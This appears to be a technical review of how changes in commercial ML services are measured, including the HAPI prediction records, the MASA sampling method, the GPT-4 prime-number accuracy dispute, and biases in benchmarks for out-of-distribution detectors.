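Suppose recordings of "one" and "four" are equally common. The service labels 98% of the ones correctly and gives the rest a single wrong label. It labels 60% of the fours "four" and 40% "five". The uncertainties are 0.20 and 0.69. The best allocation is proportional to frequency times uncertainty (pσ), so 78 of every 100 queries should be recordings of "four". If the service always gives the same wrong answer for a group, that group's uncertainty is zero, which is appropriate because a couple of queries are enough to reveal the error. Chen, Cai and colleagues prove that MASA approaches the best allocation as the query budget grows.

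MASA was tested on the 12 pairs of service and dataset where the service's predictions had changed. The table shows how many queries it took to estimate the change in the confusion matrix to within 1% with 95% probability. The accuracies come from HAPI, which covers the same services and datasets.

| Service and dataset | Examples in dataset | Accuracy in 2021 | Random sampling | MASA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
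| Google, DIGIT (speech) | 2,000 | 54% | 17,000 | 4,200 | 75% |
| IBM, DIGIT (speech) | 2,000 | 78% | 17,000 | 3,600 | 79% |
| Microsoft, DIGIT (speech) | 2,000 | 81% | 17,000 | 3,300 | 81% |
| IBM, AudioMNIST (speech) | 30,000 | 91% | 18,500 | 2,400 | 87% |
| Google, CMD (speech) | 64,727 | 92% | 15,200 | 1,600 | 89% |
| Google, AudioMNIST (speech) | 30,000 | 96% | 18,500 | 1,100 | 94% |
| Google, EXPW (faces) | 31,510 | 65% | 17,900 | 4,200 | 77% |
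| Microsoft, FER+ (faces) | 6,358 | 84% | 19,900 | 2,600 | 87% |
| Amazon, IMDB (sentiment) | 25,000 | 78% | 20,800 | 10,300 | 51% |
| Amazon, WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11,987 | 85% | 18,000 | 7,800 | 57% |
| Amazon, YELP (sentiment) | 20,000 | 89% | 19,700 | 4,500 | 77% |
| Amazon, SHOP (sentiment) | 62,774 | 91% | 20,800 | 4,800 | 77% |

MASA saved 75% to 94% of the queries for speech, 77% to 87% for faces and 51% to 77% for sentiment. Within each task, it tended to save more when the service was more accurate, probably because an accurate service leaves few uncertain groups. But accuracy doesn't explain the differences between tasks. IBM on DIGIT and Amazon on IMDB were both 78% accurate, yet MASA saved 79% of the queries for IBM and 51% for Amazon. The number of labels may be part of the reason. The speech datasets have at least ten labels and the sentiment datasets have two, so MASA has fewer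 groups to choose from for sentiment.

Some of these savings would not exist in practice. On DIGIT, MASA needed at least 3,300 queries for a dataset of 2,000 recordings. If the service answers consistently, a customer could get the exact confusion matrix with fewer queries by sending each recording once. When measured against sending the whole dataset once, the saving falls from 87% to 59% on FER+ and from 57% to 35% on WAIMAI. MASA is therefore useful only for large labelled datasets.

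MASA's value also depends on the price of a query. At the time, Google charged $60 for 10,000 speech queries and Amazon charged $0.75 for 10,000 sentiment queries. MASA would have saved a customer about $104 when checking Google's service on AudioMNIST and $0.79 when checking Amazon's on IMDB.

### What HAPI added

HAPI contains 1.76 million predictions from 63 service-dataset pairs across six tasks. It adds a third round of queries for the original tasks, made in spring 2022, and three tasks in which a service can return several labels: tagging objects in a photograph, reading Chinese text in an image, and finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Chen, Jin and colleagues queried the services for these three tasks in autumn 2020 and early 2022.

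HAPI reports that performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs, while the earlier study found changes in a third of its pairs. The higher figure doesn't show that services became less stable, because HAPI covers a longer period and different tasks, and it states no minimum size for the shifts it counts.

In HAPI's figures for the original three tasks, accuracy again changed by more than one point between 2021 and 2022 in 6 of the 12 speech pairs, but in none of the sentiment or face pairs. The rate for sentiment services had been 33% the year before.

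For the added tasks, too, the changes observed depended on when the services were queried. Between 2020 and 2022, accuracy changed most in object tagging. Everypixel's service fell from 47% to 27% on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Google's service overtook it. When Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the queries in August 2022, about six months after the previous round, the tagging services had hardly changed. But IBM's name finder had dropped from 50% to 45% on one English dataset, and Google's text reader had changed its output for more than 80% of the images in a set of Chinese signs, while its accuracy had risen by 4 points.

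A service can also improve on one dataset while getting worse on another. From 2020 to 2022, Google's object tagger lost 1% on the photographs in PASCAL and gained 3.7% on those in MIR. A customer who tested it on only one of these datasets would have missed the opposite change on the other.

The change in accuracy understates how much a service has changed, because corrected answers and new mistakes cancel out. Between 2020 and 2021, IBM's speech service changed its answers for 20.6% of the 2,000 recordings in DIGIT, but its accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 78.0%. At most 12% of the answers went from wrong to right and at most 8.7% from right to wrong, and any other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. New mistakes matter to customers whose software had worked around the old ones.

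Overall accuracy can also stay stable while accuracy for particular groups changes. The accuracy of Microsoft's speech service on AudioMNIST stayed within about 0.3 points over the three years, but the gap between its best- and worst-recognised accents changed by more than 3 points.

### When confidence changes but answers don't

HAPI records confidence scores as well as labels. On DIGIT, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose 31.7% between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell 1.5%. The confidence figure is the average change over recordings that received the same label both times, so changed labels don't explain the increase.

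Such a change would make a monitor with a fixed threshold ineffective. Suppose a customer sends every answer with confidence below 70% to a human reviewer. An answer with 50% confidence in 2020 would have about 82% in 2021 and would no longer be reviewed. The reviewer would see far fewer answers even though the service was making slightly more mistakes.

Average thresholded confidence would fail in the same way. If every score rose by 31.7 points, its estimate of the error rate would drop sharply, even though the true rate rose from 17.3% to 18.9%.

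If all the scores rose by the same amount, the ranking of the answers would not change, and the customer could repair the monitor by using labelled examples to choose a new threshold. An average can't show whether the scores all rose equally. The jump would help with monitoring for model changes, because it would be easy to detect.

The direction in which confidence moved is less certain than the summary suggests. HAPI's printed formula subtracts the later confidence from the earlier one, so a positive result should mean a fall, but the discussion of speech treats positive results as rises. For Amazon's sentiment service, the main text and a figure caption give opposite directions for the same numbers. If the discussion of speech is right, Google's and Microsoft's confidence moved opposite to their accuracy on all four speech datasets over the whole period, though some accuracy changes were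 tiny. If the formula is right, confidence and accuracy moved together. Anyone relying on this result should recalculate it from the released records. A fixed threshold fails in either case, since a general fall in confidence would send many correct answers to the human reviewer.

Everypixel's tagger shows one way confidence can rise as accuracy falls. Chen, Jin and colleagues think an update removed low-confidence labels, some of which were correct. Suppose a service tags a photograph "person" (90%), "sports ball" (78%) and "tennis racket" (45%), and all three are right. If it stops returning "tennis racket", its average confidence rises from 71% to 84%, but it finds only two of the three objects.

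### Comparing rival services

Customers could also look for errors by sending the same input to several services and checking whether they agree. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used HAPI to count the examples that all three services for a task got wrong. With only two possible labels, as with sentiment, three services that are all wrong must give the same answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Based on their figures, the comparison would have missed between 32% and 59% of the most accurate service's mistakes, depending on the dataset, compared with 23% for the brain-bleed monitor.

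Improving a service doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors it shares with its rivals. When Amazon's accuracy on WAIMAI, a set of Chinese delivery reviews, rose by 2.5 points, the update corrected its errors on 78 reviews that all three services had misjudged, but introduced errors on 78 others that the other two also misjudged. Disagreement between services is also uninformative if one of them is poor at the task. Baidu's service was only about 51% accurate on the two sets of English reviews, barely better than guessing, so it would have disagreed with a good service about half the time.

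### Limits of the records

All the datasets are public benchmarks and are easier than much real traffic. The speech recordings contain almost no background noise, and most of the reviews are short. Providers may also have trained on some of the data, which could make a service look more accurate or more stable than it would on a customer's own recordings. Chen, Jin and colleagues doubt that providers did so, because many of the licences forbid commercial use, most services scored well below the level typical of overfitting, and several got worse over time. The point about scores is weak for speech, where several services exceeded 95% on AudioMNIST.

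Yearly queries can miss changes that happen between them. IBM's accuracy on AudioMNIST was 98.3% in 2020, 91.2% in 2021 and 98.5% in 2022, so comparing only 2020 and 2022 would have missed the drop. The three figures also don't show how long the drop lasted. It could have come from a bad update that IBM later reversed, or from a fault that affected the service only around the time of the 2021 queries.

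The records have faults. Toups and colleagues dropped CMD, a set of spoken commands, because some recordings appeared more than once under the same identifier, with different predictions from the same provider in the same period. They also couldn't retrieve Face++'s 2022 predictions for one of the face datasets. HAPI's documentation, however, lists no known errors or missing information. The two Stanford papers also describe the YELP labels differently, as one omits three-star reviews and the other counts them as positive.

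Leaving out CMD hardly affects the comparison between tasks. Speech would have 5 changes in 9 pairs in each year, or 56% instead of 50%. The omission matters more for individual results, since IBM's largest gain between 2021 and 2022, 10 points, was on CMD and may partly reflect the faulty records.

### Since 2022

No known work has repeated these studies on speech or vision services since 2022. Chen, Jin and colleagues planned to query the services every six months, but in July 2025 the *HAPI* repository page still described only predictions from 2020 to 2022. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists the code as last changed more than three years ago. The later studies that track live services over time concern language-model endpoints.

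The closest comparison for speech used archived models instead of a live service. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports a summer 2022 test in which versions of Apple's speech recogniser released between 2017 and 2022 transcribed recordings of people who stutter. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 29.5% to 19.9%, and each version tested improved on the last. IBM's and Microsoft's services, by contrast, sometimes got worse on the Stanford datasets. The difference could be due to the provider, the recordings or the choice of archived versions.

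Recent tests of commercial speech services mostly compare them with each other at a single point in time. Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, made such a comparison using nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight services on the speech of people with a motor speech disorder, running all queries on 17 and 18 September 2025 so that the model versions would stay the same. The paper warns that providers revise these services without guaranteeing a version, and it comes with the code and settings needed to repeat the test.

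## How the choice of test data changes the reported result

The size and direction of a measured change depend on which labelled examples the researchers chose, even when those examples stay fixed, as in the Stanford studies of commercial services. Other studies measured this effect by changing the test data while keeping the model or the monitor the same.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers

Three of the researchers who ran the Stanford studies compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the right answer was always "yes". The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some news outlets concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

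A test like this can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change of default answer. Let π be the share of primes in the test, a the accuracy on primes and b the accuracy on composites (numbers that aren't prime). Then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)b

A model that always answers "prime" is right on every prime and wrong on every composite, so its accuracy equals the share of primes in the test. It scores 100% on a test with only primes and 50% on an even mix. If an update makes it always answer "composite", its score on the primes-only test falls from 100% to 0%, even though it could not tell primes from composites before the update.

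In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same March and June versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the default answer had switched and that neither version could really test whether a number was prime. In most cases, the models started to work through the test and then skipped to the end. One March reply listed all the right candidate divisors but concluded that none of them worked without checking them.

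In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) then added 500 composites to the 500 primes and still found a large fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, gives only the figures for this balanced set.

Chen and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor got different results because they used different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows that they are not prime. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that such shortcuts would not work. The table compares GPT-4 with two simple rules.

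| Test numbers | Always "prime" | "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Random composites | 0% | 67% | about 70% | 99.8% |
| Half primes, half random composites | 50% | 84% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Composites with no factor below 30 | 0% | 0% | close to 0% | close to 100% |

(The 99.8% follows from the published confusion matrix. The 70% assumes that the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right.)

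A rule based only on the last digit would thus have matched the March version's 84%. The replies printed by Chen and colleagues are consistent with such a rule. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, but it wrongly gave a remainder when dividing 4323 by 3. This evidence doesn't prove that the model relied on last digits, but it shows that a model could score 84% without really testing for primes. The balanced retest is therefore consistent with GPT-4 never having had the skill it seemed to lose. Its answers did become less informative, since the June version no longer separated even the easy composites from the primes.

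Testing on an even mix of primes and composites also affects the result, because only 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. Based on the figures in the table, accuracy on numbers drawn at random from that range would be about 73% in March and 89% in June. The same update therefore lowers accuracy by 95 points on primes and 33 points on an even mix, but raises it by 16 points on random numbers. If researchers report a and b separately, users can work out the accuracy for their own mix.

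Another test by Chen and colleagues is harder to explain by a switched default. It asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, they scored 27% and 32%. The March version's written steps therefore raised its accuracy on this task. The June version mostly left them out, and its replies averaged 10 characters instead of more than 2,000. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a model can do and what it does in response to a given prompt, which later training can easily change. But the happy-number test was not among the four tasks they examined, and it shows that the drop was not limited to yes-or-no questions.

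The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. On 50 programming problems, the share of replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code from the replies before testing them, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. The same update would have caused a serious failure for customers whose software ran the replies directly and improved the service for those whose software stripped the formatting.

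### Testing on outliers the detector has already seen

Testing an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector requires normal images and outliers, which usually come from another collection. Researchers often tune and test a detector on outliers from the same collection. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) added a third collection, so that detectors were tuned on outliers from one collection and tested on outliers from another.

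1. Train the underlying model on normal images.
2. Use outliers from a second collection to set the detector's threshold or to train the detector.
3. Test the detector on new normal images and on outliers from a third collection.

The researchers tried 308 combinations of image collections and artificial noise. One detector was a classifier trained to separate normal images from outliers. It was nearly perfect on the two collections it had seen, but only 68% accurate when the outliers came from a third, where guessing would score 50%. It had learned to tell those two collections apart rather than to recognize outliers in general. In general, the methods that could adapt most to the training outliers gained the most from being tested on outliers from the same collection. On larger and more varied images, the methods' average accuracy ranged from 60% to 78%.

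Using a third collection removes this advantage, but the result still depends on which collection the researcher picks. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of normal and outlier collections, all made up of small images. The detectors included maximum softmax probability (MSP), Mahalanobis distance, and ODIN, a refinement of MSP that requires access to the model's weights.

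| Comparison | Wins with all the training data | Wins with a tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance against MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No method won every comparison, so a paper that tested only two or three pairs could have ranked the methods in almost any order. MSP still clearly did worst when training data were plentiful. The amount of data matters for Mahalanobis distance because the method requires estimating how every feature varies with every other. For a network with 512 features, that means estimating about 131,000 separate numbers, which is hard to do well with a few thousand images.

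### Known objects among the outliers

The standard large tests use a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and treat images from other collections as outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets and found that many showed objects from the 1,000 classes. Some outlier classes overlapped with ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Other images included an ImageNet object incidentally, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

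Such images make a good detector look bad. Suppose a share c of the supposed outliers shows known objects, and the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. Then

apparent miss rate = c × (share of known objects accepted) + (1 − c) × true miss rate

In Places, a set of scene images, 59.5% of the images (c) are not real outliers. A perfect detector would accept 95% of these and flag all the real outliers, so it would appear to miss 57% of the set.

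*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on every outlier set, with the same accurate classifier throughout. The table combines some of these results with the audit and shows the detector that missed the fewest outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Outlier set | Share showing known objects | Best of 21 detectors | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | ViM | 1.2% |
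| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8% |
| Textures | 25.6% | Mahalanobis++ | 21.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | NNGuide | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | Mahalanobis | 40.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | NAC | 48.2% |
| NINCO | removed by hand | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | removed by hand | NECO | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

With the same classifier, the reported miss rate ranges from 1.2% to 65% across test datasets, and the best detector also varies. The reported rate for Places is 25%, far below the 57% that a perfect detector would score. The detector must have flagged many images that do contain known objects, and these false alarms counted as successes.

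Bitterwolf and colleagues found that contamination can also penalise the stronger model. In a photograph of a flying fox, a modern classifier confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which the test counted as a miss. An older classifier mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so it got credit for flagging the image. Removing images that contained known objects from the Species dataset reduced the miss rate by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6% for MSP, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

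The audit counts an image as normal, rather than as an outlier, if a known object appears anywhere in it. An operator might disagree with this definition. If the classifier's task is to name the main subject, "orange" is a wrong answer for a picture of a flying fox with an orange in it, and the operator would want an alarm.

Even clean outliers can be too easy to detect if they differ from the normal images in style or source as well as in subject. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) reduced this difference by taking outliers from the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from and checking them by hand. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The newer detectors were hardly better than MSP at recognising new classes, and they reacted more to a change in style than to a new kind of object. Zooming in on one picture of an ostrich moved it almost 40% down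 the rankings of two newer detectors, even though the classifier's answer stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues also explain why some newer detectors had seemed to improve on older tests. These detectors raise fewer alarms about normal images that the classifier gets wrong. A test for new classes counts those images as normal, so fewer alarms raise the score. But an operator who uses the monitor to catch errors gets fewer of the warnings they need.

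By contrast, the 65% miss rate on the Fi-ImageNet-1k set is probably far too high as an estimate of what a detector would miss in general use. The set's 655 images come from ImageNet's validation data, where people had mistakenly given them one of the 1,000 labels. For example, someone had labelled a fish called a Denison barb as an electric ray. More than half of the images show something closely related to the labelled class. The set is a good test of difficult cases, but ordinary traffic won't consist of images that people have already mislabelled.

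### One encoder on photographs and tissue

Most of these tests use only everyday photographs. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested the same detectors on photographs and on microscope images of tissue. Its main encoder was a version of CLIP with fixed weights. CLIP turns images and text into comparable embeddings. In the photograph tests, 100 ImageNet classes counted as normal, and images of plants, scenes and textures were the outliers. In the tissue tests, five types such as fat, muscle and tumour counted as normal, and three types that the classifier hadn't learned were the outliers. The table gives the AUROC of four of the nine detectors.

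| Outliers | MSP | Energy | Concept matching | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: iNaturalist plants | 87.9% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 93.1% |
| Photographs: SUN scenes | 90.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| Photographs: Places scenes | 90.0% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Photographs: textures | 94.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| **Average for photographs** | **90.6%** | **98.9%** | **98.1%** | **95.4%** |
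| Tissue: bowel | 29.9% | 43.6% | 31.2% | 79.6% |
| Tissue: bowel, other patients and scanners | 34.9% | 67.7% | 37.2% | 70.8% |
| Tissue: stomach | 40.5% | 51.4% | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| **Average for tissue** | **35.1%** | **54.2%** | **36.1%** | **68.0%** |

Concept matching compares an image with the names of the known classes. Energy combines all the logits z into one number:

energy = −T log Σ exp(z_k / T)

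Here T is a temperature setting. A customer can calculate MSP from ordinary class probabilities but can't calculate energy from them, because adding 5 to every logit when T is 1 lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mahalanobis distance requires embeddings.

On photographs, energy was the best of the nine detectors and MSP was among the worst, though still useful. On tissue, MSP and concept matching ranked the images the wrong way round in all three tests. Mahalanobis distance did best on average, but on stomach tissue it was hardly better than guessing.

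Two artificial examples from Tajwar and colleagues show how a confidence score can reverse. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap d between the two logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

In a linear classifier, the gap d grows with distance from the decision boundary. Suppose normal inputs have a gap of 2, which gives an MSP of 88%. An outlier far from the boundary might have a gap of 6 and an MSP of 99.8%, so it looks safer than the normal inputs. In their first example, all the outliers were far from the boundary, and MSP had an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training example had an AUROC of 100%. In their second example, the outliers were close to the boundary, near a few stray normal inputs, and MSP scored 100% while distance scored 32.5%.

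Something similar may have happened with the tissue. If two known types look alike, the classifier will be unsure about ordinary examples of both, but it can be confident about a foreign type that resembles only one of them. Mahalanobis distance could still detect the foreign type if it lay outside the usual range of the type it resembled. Wisell and Sekeh didn't test this explanation directly.

Their comparison also changes both the domain and how closely the outliers resemble the normal data. Plants and landscapes are very different from most of the objects in the photographs, whereas the foreign tissue types come from the same collections as the normal ones. The tissue outliers would probably have been harder to detect even if the encoder had represented tissue as well as it represents photographs. The fall in MSP from 91% to 35% therefore reflects both changes.

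The complete reversal also depended partly on the encoder. With a larger version of CLIP, MSP scored between 49% and 55% on the three tissue tests, which is close to chance but not reversed. An encoder trained on biomedical images raised the scores on bowel tissue, and the distance-based detectors stayed ahead. On stomach tissue, however, the same encoder gave 75.6% for energy and 59.2% for Mahalanobis distance, so distance-based detectors are not always the better choice for tissue images.

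### Detectors on crystals

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as how strongly a crystal bends light. (This benchmark is unrelated to the guard-model benchmark of the same name.) Because the networks output a single number rather than class probabilities, the detectors read the networks' embeddings. To create outliers, the team set aside groups such as oxides or cubic crystals. Five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of splitting the materials gave 264 usable tests.

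Every detector had a median AUROC within one point of 50%. The best one averaged 53.1%, and it exceeded 55% in only 13.5% of the tests. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings labelled as normal or foreign. For two properties, refractive index and stiffness under shear, this classifier averaged 60%, against 52% for the detectors, and in some tests it scored close to 100%. The embeddings for these two properties therefore contained information that the detectors did not use. For the other three properties, the trained classifier did no better than chance, so a better detector using the same embeddings would probably not help.

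In 111 of the 264 tests, the network predicted the supposed outliers at least as accurately as the normal materials, so failing to flag them did no harm. In the other 153, the best detector tended to work better where the network's errors had grown more. But the detectors were poor at finding bad predictions. Setting aside the materials they flagged gave at most 37% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect ranking of the errors would have given.

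The most useful finding for a black-box monitor may be that some foreign materials differed clearly in chemical composition even where the embeddings showed no difference. A customer knows each material's composition and could check it without access to the network. Yu and colleagues suggest this check as a next step but haven't tested it.

### Four sources of bias

The distortions in these tests have four main causes, and they don't all push the result the same way.

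| Bias | How it arises | Effect on the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy outliers | The outliers also differ from normal inputs in style, source or general subject. | The detector looks better than it would on closer cases. |
| One-sided test set | One answer is right for all or most of the examples. | The score mostly reflects the model's default answer, so it can be too high or too low. |
| Contaminated labels | Some supposed outliers are normal inputs. | A good detector looks worse, and a poor one can get credit for false alarms. |
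| Choosing on the scoring benchmark | The same outliers serve to pick or tune the detector and to test it. | The chosen detector looks better than it will on new data. |

The last bias arises even when every detector is equally good. If 21 detectors each have a true AUROC of 70% and are tested on 250 normal images and 250 outliers, chance gives each measured AUROC a standard error of about 2.3 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 21 would score about 74% on average. The real inflation is smaller, because detectors tested on the same images tend to score too high or too low together.

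The biases can also partly cancel out, so a plausible overall figure is not evidence that a test is sound. On Places, for example, contamination raises the apparent miss rate, while the change from objects to scenes probably lowers it.

### Do the remedies work?

Holding out whole domains means choosing a detector on some kinds of data and testing it on another. In the SABRE figures, someone who chose by the results on photographs would pick energy, which scores 54% on tissue, compared with 68% for Mahalanobis distance. Choosing by the tissue results would instead favor Mahalanobis distance, which scores only 3.5 points below energy on photographs. Testing on a held-out domain therefore reveals a bad choice, but it can't identify the right detector for a domain that nobody has tested. The domains must also differ enough: the two bowel collections share the same tissue types, so success on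 one is weak evidence for anything beyond bowel tissue.

Reporting a detector's result on its worst domain reveals failures that a good average can hide. Energy averages 80% over the seven tests in the SABRE table, but its worst result is 44%. MSP averages 67%, and its worst result is 30%. The worst result is less useful for choosing between the better detectors, because Mahalanobis distance and the four related detectors that Wisell and Sekeh propose all have their worst result on stomach tissue, between 53% and 54%. The worst result also cannot rise as researchers add tests, so a detector that has been tested thoroughly may look worse than one that has been tested briefly.

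A more direct remedy is to measure the detectors on a small labelled sample from the place of use. SABRE does this by giving each detector a weight based on its AUROC, A, in the sample:

weight = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 74% gets a weight of 0.48, and one at or below 50% gets no weight. On the main bowel test, averaging all nine detectors equally gave an AUROC of 68.6%, because the reversed detectors cancelled out some of the useful ones. The weighted average reached 78.7%, close to the 79.9% of the best single detector.

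The full system also has three language-model agents that decide which detectors to run on each image. It reached 76.3% with fewer than three detectors per image, but choosing detectors at random with the same weights reached 76.6%. The benefit came from the labelled sample, and the agents' choices did not measurably improve accuracy in this test. Wisell and Sekeh also varied the size of the sample.

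| Labelled images | AUROC | Detectors given no weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.1% | 4 |
| 100 | 76.1% | 3 |
| 150 | 76.3% | 4 |
| 200 | 72.0% | 4 |
| 250 | 75.7% | 4 |

More labels did not steadily improve the result. Fifty were enough here because the good detectors were easy to tell from the bad ones. With 25 normal and 25 foreign images, a measured AUROC has a standard error of about 7 or 8 points, which is precise enough to reject a detector whose true AUROC is 30%. It is not precise enough to rank detectors between 75% and 80%, but choosing the wrong one of those loses at most about 5 points. The Energy detector, with an AUROC of 44%, would appear better than chance in about one in five samples of this size.

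The sample can't add a signal that the detectors lack. On stomach tissue, the weighted system scored 51.4%, and the best single detector scored only 52.1%. In the older tests, the ranking of detectors also varied even with local examples. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned ODIN and Mahalanobis distance with outliers, Mahalanobis distance won 11 of the 16 comparisons with all the training data, but only 6 with a tenth of it.

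A more serious limitation is that SABRE's labelled sample contained the same three foreign tissue types as the test. Shafaei and colleagues criticised this arrangement, although fitting nine weights carries much less risk of overfitting than training a whole neural network. The experiment shows that a hospital can find a suitable detector for kinds of foreign tissue it already has examples of, but not that the same weights would suit a blurred slide or tissue from another organ.

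Knowing what the foreign inputs will be can matter more than the choice of detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that match images to written labels. With ordinary confidence scores, the models missed an average of 78% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers. The miss rate fell to 59% when the team added a language model's suggested names for similar but foreign objects, and to 14% with the outliers' actual names. No operator could have the complete list in advance, but one with a narrow range of foreign inputs, such as a hospital department, could come closer.

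The work needed to label a sample also depends on how rare the foreign inputs are. If they make up 2% of the traffic, an operator has to label about 1,250 random inputs to find 25 of them. Collecting known problem cases from an archive takes less work, but the weights are then based on the kinds of foreign input that someone has already noticed.
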